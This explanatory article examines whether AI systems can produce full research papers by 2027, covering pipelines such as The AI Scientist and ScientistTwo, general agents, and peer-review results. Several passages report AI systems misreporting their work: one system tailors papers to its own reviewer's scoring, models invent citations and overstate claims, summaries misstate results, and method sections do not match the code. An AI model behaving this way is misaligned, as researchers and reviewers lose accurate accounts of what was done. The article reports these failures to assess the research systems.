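# Can AI systems produce full research papers by 2027, and which parts of research are easiest to automate?

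## What would count as an AI system producing a full research paper?

A research paper describes a question, what the researchers did to answer it, and the result, with enough evidence for other people to check. Automating research means having computer programs do some or all of that work. Since 2024, much of the effort has focused on language models, neural networks that are trained on very large amounts of text and can also write code and operate other software. The forecast is that by around 2027, a researcher could state a problem and such a system could come up with ideas, carry out the work and draft the complete paper. Much of the evidence comes from machine learning, the field that builds these models, largely because its experiments usually run entirely on computers.

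Whether AI systems can produce full research papers by 2027 depends a lot on how much of the work they have to do and who has to be satisfied with the result.

### From DENDRAL to the first machine-written papers

Computer scientists have tried to automate discovery since the 1960s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces this work back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum (roughly, the weights of the fragments it breaks into), and to Meta-DENDRAL, which learned rules for reading such spectra from examples. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's AM generated mathematical concepts and conjectures. In the 1980s, BACON recovered known physical laws by searching tables of measurements for constant ratios and products. In 1986, Don Swanson linked published evidence on fish oil and blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation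 disorder that no publication had directly connected to fish oil.

Adam, a robot that King and his colleagues built in the 2000s, covered more of the process than any of these. It formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. King calls his own machine the first to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, accept that Adam produced knowledge no human had supplied, but they point out that people had engineered its model of the organism, its assays, its search space and its hardware in advance. People also still wrote the papers. In 2024, language-model systems, most visibly The AI Scientist, began to produce complete manuscripts.

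### The stages of research, in one small study

Judging how much of a paper an AI system produced requires a list of the parts of the research process, and surveys of the field divide that process differently. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses eight stages and continues past the paper to posters, slides and videos. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) uses ten and ends with curation after publication. For a single paper, the relevant parts are choosing the question, searching the literature, forming a hypothesis, designing the study, running it, analysing the results, writing and checking.

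*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a small study, written that year by a later version of The AI Scientist, that shows all of them. The study was about compositional generalisation, which is whether a neural network that has learned parts in some combinations can handle new combinations of them. The main network was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

1. Choosing the question. The developers gave the system the theme of a workshop, which was negative results and surprises in deep learning. It generated about forty ideas in two batches, and the developers picked three to pursue.
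2. Searching the literature. The system looked up existing papers so that its ideas would not repeat them. It still failed to cite the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that introduced the LSTM.
3. Forming a hypothesis. The network should generalise better if training discourages its internal representation from jumping around between one symbol and the next.
4. Designing the study. Training a network means minimising a quantity called the loss. The system proposed a loss of the form *task error + λ × change between successive embeddings*, where an embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a symbol inside the network and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The initial plan included machine translation and other real-world tasks, but the finished study used only artificial arithmetic expressions.
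5. Running it. The system wrote the code, debugged it, and trained networks with and without the penalty.
6. Analysing the results. The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes got in the way of training. More complex expressions made generalisation worse with or without it. One figure caption misinterpreted the validation loss.
7. Writing. The system produced the whole manuscript, figures and references included, and no person edited the text.
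8. Checking. The system criticised its own figures and drafts along the way. Afterwards the developers read the code and found an overlap of about 57% between the training data and the test data.

Research doesn't always follow these stages in order. Kong and colleagues note that a reviewer's criticism can send researchers back to run more experiments, and that an early error can grow as it passes through later stages. The overlapping data is an example of such an error, which the system introduced when it built its datasets. The error went unnoticed through the analysis and writing until somebody looked at the code.

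### Agents, end-to-end systems and two kinds of task

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools (code, the web, files), so it can carry out many steps by itself. The scaffold, which many writers call a harness, is the software around the model that provides these tools, along with memory, instructions and sometimes helper agents.

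An end-to-end system is an agent, or a group of agents, that goes from a topic or problem to a finished manuscript without human research input. How much human involvement this definition allows is debatable. In the LSTM study, nobody edited the code, results or text, but people chose three ideas out of forty, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each. The developers compare this to a professor deciding which student's work is ready to send out. In their later account, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) add that the system would still have produced the same papers without the filtering, along with others and at greater total cost.

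The filtering does not seem to undermine the claim that the system can write such a paper. But it leaves open how often the system succeeds, and the developers say they were looking for at least one success and did not measure a rate. That rate is most of what matters to a researcher who hands over one problem and waits for one paper.

King sets a stricter standard, reserving the name "AI Scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, tests them, interprets the results and revises its beliefs. He says that a language model that writes a research paper does not necessarily qualify, because he sees the paper as a by-product of this scientific process.

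The kind of task matters as well. A program can score the result of a verifiable task, such as lowering the LSTM's error on a fixed set of expressions, so an agent can make progress by trying changes and keeping those that improve the score. An open-ended question, such as "Does this penalty make neural networks compositional?", has no fixed score, because the researcher must also decide which networks, data and comparisons would answer it. The workshop's reviewers objected to roughly these choices, because they thought an experiment centred on one architecture and artificial arithmetic could not support a conclusion about neural networks in general. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that most recent tests of autonomous AI research use verifiable tasks. Such tests don't require an agent to choose between candidate hypotheses, or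 to recognise that an approach has failed and start again.

### A dataset, a stated problem or a broad topic

Systems also differ in what a person hands them at the start.

Some AI systems start from a dataset. For example, data-to-paper searches data that people have already collected for a finding worth reporting, and links every number in the manuscript to the line of code that produced it. The person who provides the dataset has already settled much of the research, because the data limit which questions the system can investigate.

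Others begin with a stated problem, meaning a research question without the answer or the method. Agent Laboratory, which Beneventano and colleagues describe, leaves the initial idea to a human researcher and automates the rest. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the central question of a real, unpublished paper. The forecast concerns systems that begin this way. A person does the first of the eight stages and the system does the other seven, so "generating ideas" here means finding hypotheses and methods for somebody else's question.

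The remaining option is to start from a broad topic, as the LSTM study did with a workshop theme. In 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira went further. They gave groups of agents a scope that could be as wide as a whole field and a standing instruction to make useful progress, but supplied no scientific ideas themselves.

Starting from a broad topic is probably easier in one respect than starting from a researcher's stated problem, even though the person supplies less. A system given only a topic can pick a question that it happens to be able to answer, and the developers can discard the runs that failed. Neither is possible when a researcher sets the problem. If the problem needs real-world data and larger models, a negative result on toy arithmetic is not an adequate answer. Success from a broad topic is therefore weaker evidence for the forecast than it first appears.

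### Five bars a paper might have to clear

The lowest bar is a complete manuscript, with a method, results, figures and references in the right format. Such manuscripts have become cheap to produce. Kong and colleagues estimate that a paper from the original AI Scientist cost about $15, and report that another system, FARS, produced 100 papers while running continuously for 228 hours. But a finished look is weak evidence that the research is sound. According to Beneventano and colleagues, the characteristic failure of full-paper systems is a convincing manuscript that makes claims the underlying work does not fully support.

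The next two bars involve peer review, in which other researchers read a submission and recommend whether to accept it. In blind review they do not know who, or what, wrote it. The most prestigious places to publish in machine learning are large annual conferences such as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and NeurIPS. Each has a main conference, which publishes finished work, and a set of workshops, which are smaller meetings on a theme that welcome preliminary results and ask for less. The workshop that considered the LSTM study accepted 70% of submissions, as Yamada and colleagues report, against 32% for the main ICLR conference in the same year. For the following year, ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances, a rate of 27.4%. (That figure includes the papers whose authors withdrew them. Among the 13,763 papers that received a decision,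 the rate works out at about 39%.)

Main-conference acceptance is a higher bar than workshop acceptance, but it is also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can exploit that noise by submitting many papers and announcing only the acceptances.

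A fourth standard is approval by an expert on the paper's specific question. A conference reviewer has a few hours and may know the area only loosely, while someone who has spent months on the same question knows which answers are trivial and which experiments would be convincing. Kirgis and colleagues use such experts in a test they call shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. These graders know that a machine wrote the manuscript and may prefer their own approach, so the test has a bias that blind review avoids.

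The final standard is that the result is correct, new and useful, which is the purpose of research. Other people, rather than a committee, establish this over time by repeating the work, checking whether it had been done before, and building on it.

The LSTM study meets some of these criteria but not others. It was a complete manuscript. Three workshop reviewers, who knew that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-generated but not which, gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it above the acceptance threshold. The developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand. They never submitted it to a main conference, and they judged that it lacked the depth and rigour for one.

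Nobody showed the paper to an expert on that exact question, and the two reviews the developers published suggest why this matters. One reviewer recommended acceptance but marked a confidence level that means they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The other, who gave the 7, summarised the method as a penalty on the LSTM's hidden state (its running memory of the sequence), but the code applied the penalty to the input embeddings. The developers had noted that the unclear description could cause this misreading.

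As for correctness, the overlap of about 57% between training and test data is a serious problem, because the test is supposed to show how the network handles expressions it has not met before. A network can do well partly by remembering expressions from training, and this could have hidden a real benefit from the penalty. The conclusion may still be true, but the experiment is weak support for it. None of the reviewers mentioned the overlap in their published comments, which is unsurprising because it was visible only in the code.

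These standards also can't be neatly ranked from lowest to highest, because a main conference can accept a wrong result or reject a correct one over poor writing or an unsympathetic committee.

Whether AI systems can produce full research papers by 2027 depends on the standard. Systems produced complete manuscripts in 2024. In 2025, one of three submissions met the workshop standard, after people had chosen which papers to submit. Kirgis and colleagues note that a company, Intology, also reported a main-conference acceptance that year for its system Zochi at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, with people involved in preparing the manuscript and replying to reviewers. If the standard is one accepted paper, from any starting point and with some human help, someone could reasonably think the forecast has nearly come true already. It is a much higher standard for a system to take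 a researcher's own problem and return an answer she can rely on.

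## How does a system turn a stated problem into a finished paper?

Existing systems differ mainly in how much of the research process their developers fix in advance. Some developers write a pipeline, a program that calls language models in a set order, first for ideas, then for experiments, then for writing. The AI Scientist and ScientistTwo work this way. Other developers give a general-purpose agent a research question, some instructions and a budget, and let it work out the order.

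### The AI Scientist: from a topic to an idea

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist with researchers at Oxford and in Canada, and *Nature* published the full description in March 2026. The system uses models from 2024 and 2025, so its papers are a poor guide to what current models can do. Its design is still worth understanding because it is unusually well documented and later systems use many of the same steps.

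Sakana AI describes two versions of the system, an earlier one that starts from a code template and a later one that starts from a broad research direction. A template is a small working program that trains a familiar kind of model on a standard dataset, such as a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. People write the template and run it once. That run gives the system a baseline, a result from an existing method that a new method should beat.

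In both versions, a language model builds an archive of ideas by reviewing its earlier proposals and generating a new one that differs from them. In the template-based version, each idea has a title, an experimental plan, and the model's own scores from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. People started each batch with one or two simple ideas, such as changing the learning rate, and the system added about fifty more.

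The system then checks whether someone has already done the work. The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for up to ten rounds and reads the abstracts of the top ten results each time. It discards the idea if it finds a paper that overlaps significantly. If it finds none after enough searching, it counts the idea as novel, so an unoriginal idea can pass if the model used the wrong search terms. The template-free version searches while it drafts the proposal and must search at least once before it settles on an idea.

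### Searching through possible experiments

When the system starts from a template, it plans up to five experiments and runs them one after another. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template for each experiment. If the code crashes, Aider reads the error message and tries again, up to four times. This is inexpensive, but the system follows only a single sequence of experiments.

The template-free version writes its own code and replaces the linear sequence of experiments with a tree search. Each node is one attempt at an experiment. According to Yamada and colleagues, a node holds the plan in words, the script, any error message, the running time, the measured results and the figures, plus comments from other models on the code and figures. A node is labelled "buggy" if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds a problem with a figure, such as a missing legend. Otherwise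 it is labelled "non-buggy".

To grow the tree, the system picks several nodes at once and adds a child to each. With some preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model chooses the most promising working node based on the results, training curves and plots, and the system tries to improve on it. The new nodes run in parallel for up to an hour each. A branch usually stops growing because other nodes keep looking better or because its repairs reach a limit (three deep for the workshop papers), rather than because the system rejects it outright.

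The search has four stages, each with its own tree and, for the workshop papers, its own allowance of nodes:

1. First implementation (21 nodes). The aim is a simple version of the experiment that runs without errors.
2. Tuning (12 nodes). The system adjusts settings such as the learning rate until training is stable on at least two datasets.
3. Research agenda (12 nodes). The system runs the main experiments until it has used up its allowance.
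4. Ablations (12 nodes). An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. If a new method has three components and works equally well without one of them, that component isn't the reason it works.

At the end of each stage, a language model compares the nodes at the tips of the tree and chooses one to start the next stage. The system also repeats experiments with different random seeds so it can report the average result and how much results vary.

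A larger search seems to help. Papers scored higher when the developers allowed more nodes, although the scores came from their own automated reviewer.

### One run through the tree

Yamada and colleagues publish the intermediate outputs of a run on shortcuts in image recognition. If colour correlates with the right answer in the training images, a network may learn the colour and ignore the shape. The system proposed penalising this by minimising *error + λ × (∂error/∂α)²*, where α controls how far an image's colour is faded to grey and λ is again the weight of the penalty. If changing α doesn't affect the error, the network isn't relying on colour and the penalty is zero.

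In the first stage, the system trained networks on coloured handwritten digits. Its main measure was worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy on any of the 20 combinations of digit and colour. Three nodes that used the penalty reached 69.6%, 94.9% and 95.6%, so implementation details mattered a lot.

The second stage added images of clothing and tuned the settings. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 94.4% to 95.4% on the digits but made almost no difference on the clothing (31.5% without it and 31.1% with it).

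The third stage added tinted photographs and tried three variants of the penalty. Every method, including the one with no penalty, now scored 100% on the digits and the clothing, so those two tests no longer showed any difference between them. On the photographs, worst-group accuracy was 80.9% without the penalty, 81.5% with the best variant and 71.1% with a variant called "multi-scale".

The system ran ten ablations in the fourth stage. The published one compares four ways of setting λ during training. Overall accuracy on the photographs was 44%, against about 91% for the unpenalised network in the previous stage. The plan for this ablation also moved the penalty from the network's error to its predictions, and something else in the set-up may have changed too. These differences make it hard to use the result to explain the earlier ones.

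The next stage receives the chosen node's code and measurements, along with language models' notes on them. These notes can be wrong. In the third stage, the multi-scale variant had the lowest worst-group accuracy on the photographs and the widest gap between overall and worst-group accuracy, yet the summary credited it with "reducing spurious correlations". The correct numbers were in the same record, so a careful writer could have caught the mistake, but the model that drafts the paper works largely from such summaries.

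### From notes to manuscript

The template-based version fills in a blank conference template section by section, using its notes and plots. The template-free version drafts the whole document at once, then revises it several times, while an image-reading model checks that the captions match the figures.

To find citations, the system searches Semantic Scholar for up to 20 rounds. For each paper it might cite, it writes a short justification that guides how the text uses the reference. The process ends when the automated reviewer scores the finished manuscript, so a bad review doesn't lead to new experiments.

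### ScientistTwo: starting from a method to beat

ScientistTwo, a pipeline from Google Cloud AI Research, runs new experiments after a bad review. It uses Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline's input as a scientific problem. In the tests, each problem came from a published machine-learning paper and its code, and the task was to improve on that paper's method.

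One of these papers was about forecasting time series, such as electricity use. Its method looks up similar stretches of past data and uses them to adjust the forecast. ScientistTwo begins by listing the existing method's limitations. Here it wrote that the method treats each retrieved curve as a single block, which can cause a sudden jump where the forecast starts, mix up long-term trends with short-term ripples, and make the forecast worse when the retrieved data are irrelevant.

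The system then generates ideas for fixing the limitations and ranks them by novelty. Before the system tests any of them, a coding agent reproduces the published method's main results on a small part of the benchmark (the standard set of tests). This step addresses a complaint in *AI-Supervisor* (March 2026) that no existing system reproduced its own baselines, so none could verify the claims it built on.

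The highest-ranked ideas go through the same small test. A critic agent discards those that do much worse than the baseline, approves those that consistently beat it, and sends the rest back for tuning, up to a limit. Approved ideas must then beat the original published result on the full benchmark.

After each round, another agent reads records of the successes and failures and proposes revised ideas. The system also adds some untested ideas from the original list to avoid getting stuck on variations of its early attempts. It stops once enough ideas have worked or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. If nothing has worked by then, it doesn't write a paper. ScientistTwo therefore couldn't have written a paper like the LSTM study, whose main finding was that the penalty didn't help.

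For the forecasting problem, the system devised a method that splits each retrieved curve into slow and fast components and learns how much weight to give each one. The method ignores the retrieved data if they don't help. Average squared error across seven datasets fell from 0.1940 to 0.1892, or about 2.5%. The gain is real but small, and the original researchers had already chosen the measure.

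The system then runs ablations to help explain the method. If a component appears useless or harmful, the system revises the method and keeps the revision only if the results improve.

The system then drafts the paper and sends it to an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer, which scores it from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, a rebuttal agent plans and runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms, then updates the manuscript. Finally, a meta-review agent either accepts the paper or sends the method itself back for more work.

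The rebuttal loop probably improves the papers at first. Nam and colleagues tested it on 49 problems and scored the papers with both ScholarPeer, which guided the revisions, and an outside automated reviewer, which did not. One round of review raised the acceptance rate from 47% to 80% with ScholarPeer and from 49% to 73% with the outside reviewer. Another round raised ScholarPeer's rate to 94%, but the outside reviewer's fell slightly, to 69%. By then the system seems to have been mostly tailoring the papers to ScholarPeer's scoring.

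Other agents check for rule-breaking code, invented references, and differences between the method section and the code. When the developers left out the last check, 11 of 49 papers described a method that didn't match the code.

### A general agent with instructions and a budget

For their main shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, instead of building a pipeline. They gave the model a research question, some general guidance on doing research, a Linux computer in the cloud, and web access. Each agent had six days, credits for renting graphics processors, and $3,000 for calls to the model.

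The agent could see how much time and money it had left, delegate work to helper agents and keep a research log. One helper reviewed the paper using only the finished PDF and a conference review form. The agent could also send drafts to three outside review tools. It was told to explore for 48 hours before starting to write, though a helper agent could waive this if it judged the exploration sufficient.

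The agent decided everything else. One of the two questions was how to detect when a table of data has shifted away from the data a prediction model was built for. The agent tested its initial hypotheses, abandoned each one and decided to write a paper about the negative result. It rented processors and fixed them when they kept crashing. It revised the paper through ten rounds of AI review. Repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

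This approach avoids a weakness of pipelines, which is that their developers have to anticipate what a project will need. But it depends on the agent's judgement about when to keep exploring and when to stop. The agent working on the other question planned to spend about two days comparing methods and settled on one after five hours. A pipeline can force a system to try several ideas and run ablations whether or not the model thinks they are necessary. (The authors of the original papers rejected both manuscripts.)

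Some designs fall in between. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes six agents that share a set of files. One of them turns hypotheses into instruction documents, with step-by-step tasks and guidance on avoiding likely failures, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, carries them out. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) departs further from a fixed plan by having agents form teams around promising hypotheses and tell one another what has failed. In one test on speeding up language model training, the teams found seven further improvements from a starting point where a single agent found none. AutoScientists doesn't write papers, but the result suggests that sharing failures and working in parallel can help with running experiments.

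### What people still supply

All of these systems depend on some human input, and the amount is easy to underestimate from a description like "fully autonomous".

| Design | Starting point | Code and baseline | Data and metrics | Choice of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, with template | A template and one or two simple ideas | People wrote the code and ran the baseline | Included in the template | Developers picked papers to showcase |
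| The AI Scientist, without template | A broad topic | The system wrote its own | People listed or prepared datasets; a model chose the metrics | People chose among ideas, runs and manuscripts |
| ScientistTwo | A published paper | Included with the paper | Included with the paper | The system chose |
| General agent | A research question | The agent wrote its own | The agent chose | One main run per question |

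The topic can be very loose. Jeff Clune, one of the developers of The AI Scientist, gives the example "Come up with something interesting to study on how the AI learns" in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. For the workshop submissions, though, the developers steered some of the ideas towards practical fields such as agriculture and public health, and picked suitable datasets, including one of crop pests.

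They also discarded a lot of material. Yamada and colleagues count 25 ideas in the batch that led to the LSTM study, and eight attempts at the experiments and 24 write-ups for the one manuscript they submitted. The pest-detection paper came from a separate batch of 136 ideas. The two batches total 161 ideas, more than the roughly forty given in the developers' 2025 report.

ScientistTwo chooses its own outputs, but it starts with far more, because somebody has already found a problem worth working on, assembled the data, decided how to measure success and written working code. A researcher with a new problem may have no data, measure of success or code. Nam and colleagues present their system as needing a person only to specify the challenge, but their tests don't show how well it would work without a published solution to start from. The general agent is the only design in the table that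 began with roughly what the forecast assumes.

Even the general agent needed some help. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked both agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to follow. Other systems have needed more help. "AutoResearchClaw" (2026) compares its system with rivals only on the experiments, because most of them couldn't reliably complete a paper without supervision.

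### Time and cost per paper

Using templates and 2024 models, The AI Scientist produced papers at a cost of about $10 to $15 each. A batch of about fifty ideas took around 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors and yielded 12 to 37 complete papers, depending on topic and model.

Clune estimated in Scientific American in 2026 that the template-free version could produce a paper for about $140 within 15 hours, which was also the limit the developers set on a run. If $140 covers one run, the eight experimental attempts behind the LSTM study would have cost about $1,100, and people still had to read the drafts and pick one. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, told the magazine that a graduate student might take a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper.

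In September 2026, ScientistTwo took an average of 2.5 days and $3,765, including computing costs, to produce a paper. Most of this went on refining and testing ideas. The average covers 33 problems from NeurIPS papers. The system solved 33 of the 38 problems it tried, so the average seems to leave out the cost of the failures.

Each of the two general agents spent roughly $1,000 to $1,200 of its $3,000, plus the cost of the graphics processors.

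A paper therefore costs more to produce than it did in 2024, even though a given amount of AI work has become cheaper, because developers now pay for more experiments, better models and more rounds of checking. A few thousand dollars is still not much for a good research paper, but it is a lot for a university lab to spend on a manuscript that may be useless.

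## Have AI-written papers passed peer review?

AI-written papers have passed peer review, but mostly at workshops, and with people choosing or checking the papers. In 2025, papers from at least two systems passed review at ICLR workshops. Developers have also claimed acceptances at two leading conferences, but people did part of the work in both cases, and one of the claims is hard to check.

### Workshop papers in 2025

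The best-documented case is still the LSTM study, one of three papers by The AI Scientist that its developers submitted to an ICLR workshop. They agreed on that number with the organisers beforehand, to avoid overburdening the reviewers, and submitted nothing elsewhere. Yamada and colleagues say they chose papers whose idea fitted the workshop's theme, whose code ran and did what the idea required, and whose formatting was correct. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes the selection more loosely, as the three papers the team thought were best, considering quality and variety.

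The other two papers fell short. The LSTM study's average score of 6.33 was comfortably above the cut, in roughly the top 45% of submissions. But it never went through meta-review, where the organisers weigh the reviewers' reports and make the final decision, because they already knew that the developers would withdraw it. "Passed peer review" therefore means that its scores were high enough. That seems fair, since the organisers told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper.

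Getting one of three papers accepted is not a strong result at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. If each paper had a 70% chance, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 97%, and even if each had only a 35% chance, it would be 73%. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. The developers themselves thought that only one of the three was good enough even for a workshop.

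It probably also helped that the workshop invited negative results, since a system that tries many ideas, most of which fail, produces plenty of them. Sakana AI defends the choice of workshop by saying that negative results are useful and researchers have too few places to publish them. That's true, but it takes less evidence to report that a penalty didn't work than to claim a better method.

The startup Autoscience Institute had a higher success rate with its agent, Carl. ICLR 2025 workshops accepted three of the four papers it submitted. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, the review was double-blind (authors and reviewers didn't know each other's identities), and the papers had "varying levels of human input". Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*, reports that a workshop then accepted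 a full-length paper from an improved version of Carl. The paper used a language model's internal representation of the first few tokens (pieces of words) to predict whether the model would refuse a request, and it reported 93.1% accuracy. The company says that people edited only the citations and formatting.

Autoscience and Sakana AI disagree about whose result counts for more. Autoscience cites its higher acceptance rate and notes that its papers went through meta-review. Sakana AI describes a rival group, possibly Autoscience, that submitted to a "Tiny Papers" track. People wrote the related-work section of those papers, polished the language and fixed the citations. Reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers. Both companies wanted to be first, so neither is a neutral judge of the other.

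The three-out-of-four figure also doesn't measure Carl's success rate at research. Autoscience founder Eliot Cowan told Buntz that the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read.

### Main conferences and a journal

Intology claims that Zochi had a paper accepted to the main conference at ACL, a higher standard than any of these. But according to Scientific American, people checked the results before submission and replied to the reviewers. Both jobs matter. A proper check of the LSTM study's results would probably have found the overlap between its training and test data. Replying to reviewers can mean explaining a choice, conceding a point or running another experiment. The case is decent evidence that a system and a few competent people can produce a main-conference paper together, but it doesn't show whether Zochi could have done so alone.

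In 2026, a Russian group made a claim that is closer to the forecast. The business magazine Инк reports that researchers at the AIRI institute, Innopolis University and ITMO built a system of AI agents that takes a task from a person, reads the literature, runs experiments on cloud servers and writes the paper. An international computing conference accepted the system's paper on the internet of things after blind review. Инк puts the conference at level A*, the top grade in a common ranking of computer science conferences. The system reportedly did about 90% of the work, and scientists did the rest by checking and validating it.

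If the details hold up, a system given a task by researchers got a paper into a top conference with fairly little help. But Инк names neither the conference nor the paper, and the group doesn't plan to release the system soon. It is also unclear how many papers the group submitted. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it is hard to interpret, because checking might take a tenth of the hours and still make the difference between a correct paper and a wrong one.

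A test at the journal IEEE Access went worse, and neither of the two manuscripts reached peer review. 林 (2026), in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*, describes how Benjamin Skuse, a journalist at the magazine IEEE Spectrum, made the optics manuscripts with AI and gave them to the journal. Its executive editor, Jenny Mahoney, had agreed to the test in advance, so she knew they were made with AI.

Skuse made the first manuscript with the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. It described research that nobody had done. One integrity-checking tool flagged 12 invented citations, and another could not verify 24 of the references. Gaetano Assanto, a physicist who works on the topic, thought the manuscript looked professional but doubted some of its physical claims.

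For the second manuscript, Skuse used the end-to-end system FARS, which proposed a study, ran the computations and wrote them up. He then removed the notice that an automated system had done the research and put his own name on the paper. Mahoney found no invented citations this time. She said the journal would still reject the paper because it relied heavily on preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. She also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the figures, which the integrity tools had missed.

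FARS, which runs experiments, did better than the chatbots. But Mahoney's objections concerned references and figures, and nobody has independently verified the computations. The test is therefore better evidence of how such manuscripts fare in a journal's initial screening than of whether the science was good.

### A conference for AI authors

Company announcements leave out most of the failures. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI system to be the main author of each paper, gives a fuller record because it accepted submissions from anyone and published the rejected papers too. Its *Paper Submissions* lists every paper with its reviews, scores and reported level of AI involvement.

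*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three language models scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48, or 19% of the complete submissions.

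Authors also had to state how much of the work AI had done at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. In the highest category, AI did at least 95% of the work. Papers in that category at all four stages made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances, or about 59 submissions and 7 acceptances. The conference therefore accepted roughly 12% of these papers and 21% of the rest.

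Human involvement probably improves a paper, but this is weak evidence for it. The fully AI-driven group had only about seven acceptances, so the gap could be due to chance. People who spend more time on a paper may also be better researchers or have picked a better topic. Authors also rated AI's share of the work themselves, and they may have overstated it because the conference was meant for papers with a high AI share.

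AI did more than half the work at every stage in 56.7% of submitted papers and 55.3% of accepted ones. If human involvement made a difference, it seems to have been enough for humans to do less than half the work.

Authors were most involved in developing hypotheses and designing experiments, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. Some complained that the models' ideas stuck too closely to the templates they had been given or lacked expertise in the field. Others reported invented references and exaggerated claims. The division of labour doesn't directly measure what AI was bad at, because researchers may simply prefer to choose the question themselves and hand over the write-up.

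Acceptance at Agents4Science also differed from acceptance at an ordinary conference because everyone knew that AI had led the research, and language models chose which papers a human expert would see. The models' scores varied widely. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Where human experts also scored the papers, Gemini's scores differed from theirs by an average of 2.73 points. An automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 142 of the 253 submissions.

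These results are from 2025, and most accepted papers used general-purpose chat models of that time. Only 16.7% used a specialised research agent.

### How much does one acceptance show?

Even at a top conference, acceptance depends a lot on luck, as the NeurIPS experiments in which two committees reviewed the same papers showed. Yamada and colleagues, who used the 2021 experiment as a benchmark for their automated reviewer, report that when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 52% of the time, and that 17% of the papers rejected by one committee were accepted by the other.

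If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would disagree on 37.5% of decisions, compared with about a quarter at NeurIPS, and each would reject 75% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees agreed more often than that, so reviews do contain information about quality, though not very much about any one paper.

The 17% figure matters for AI-written papers because a system can produce many of them. Suppose a developer has four papers that one committee would reject, and each has a 17% chance of acceptance by another. The chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53%. This estimate is too high for a weak system, because the papers in the experiment included near misses and a bad manuscript would have a lower chance.

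More generally, if each paper has a probability *p* of acceptance and a developer submits *n* of them, the chance of at least one acceptance is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 submissions is accepted is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer could then truthfully announce that its AI had passed peer review, although 19 out of 20 papers would normally be rejected. At Clune's estimate of $140 per paper, producing all 20 would cost $2,800. The calculation assumes independent outcomes, but papers from the same system tend to share weaknesses, so the real chance would probably be somewhat lower.

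An acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing how many papers the developer submitted. The AI Scientist's developers handled this well. They fixed the number in advance, used one venue and reported both failures, so the acceptance wasn't picked from many unreported submissions to different workshops.

The developers did, however, choose which papers to submit, so the reviewers were assessing the developers' judgement as well as the system's work.

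Selection also happens across the field, because several companies and universities have built these systems and a group whose papers all fail has little reason to publicise it. Even if all the announcements are honest, together they will make the systems look more reliable than they are.

A more convincing test would fix the number of problems beforehand, submit whatever the system produced for each one, and report every acceptance and rejection. The AI Scientist's workshop experiment had some of these features, but nobody appears to have run a test with all of them at a main conference.

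### The case for blind review

Yamada and colleagues reply that submitting to blind review is perhaps "the ultimate and fairest test", because human papers face the same one. They compare it to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Sakana AI adds that there is a case for judging the science on its merits before revealing that an AI did it, because reviewers might otherwise be biased against it.

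Human authors also get lucky with reviewers, and good research groups don't submit every project they try. Many accepted human papers would fail a second review, so it would be unfair to dismiss an AI-written paper because it might fail one. Tests that avoid blind review, such as shadow evaluations, have their own biases.

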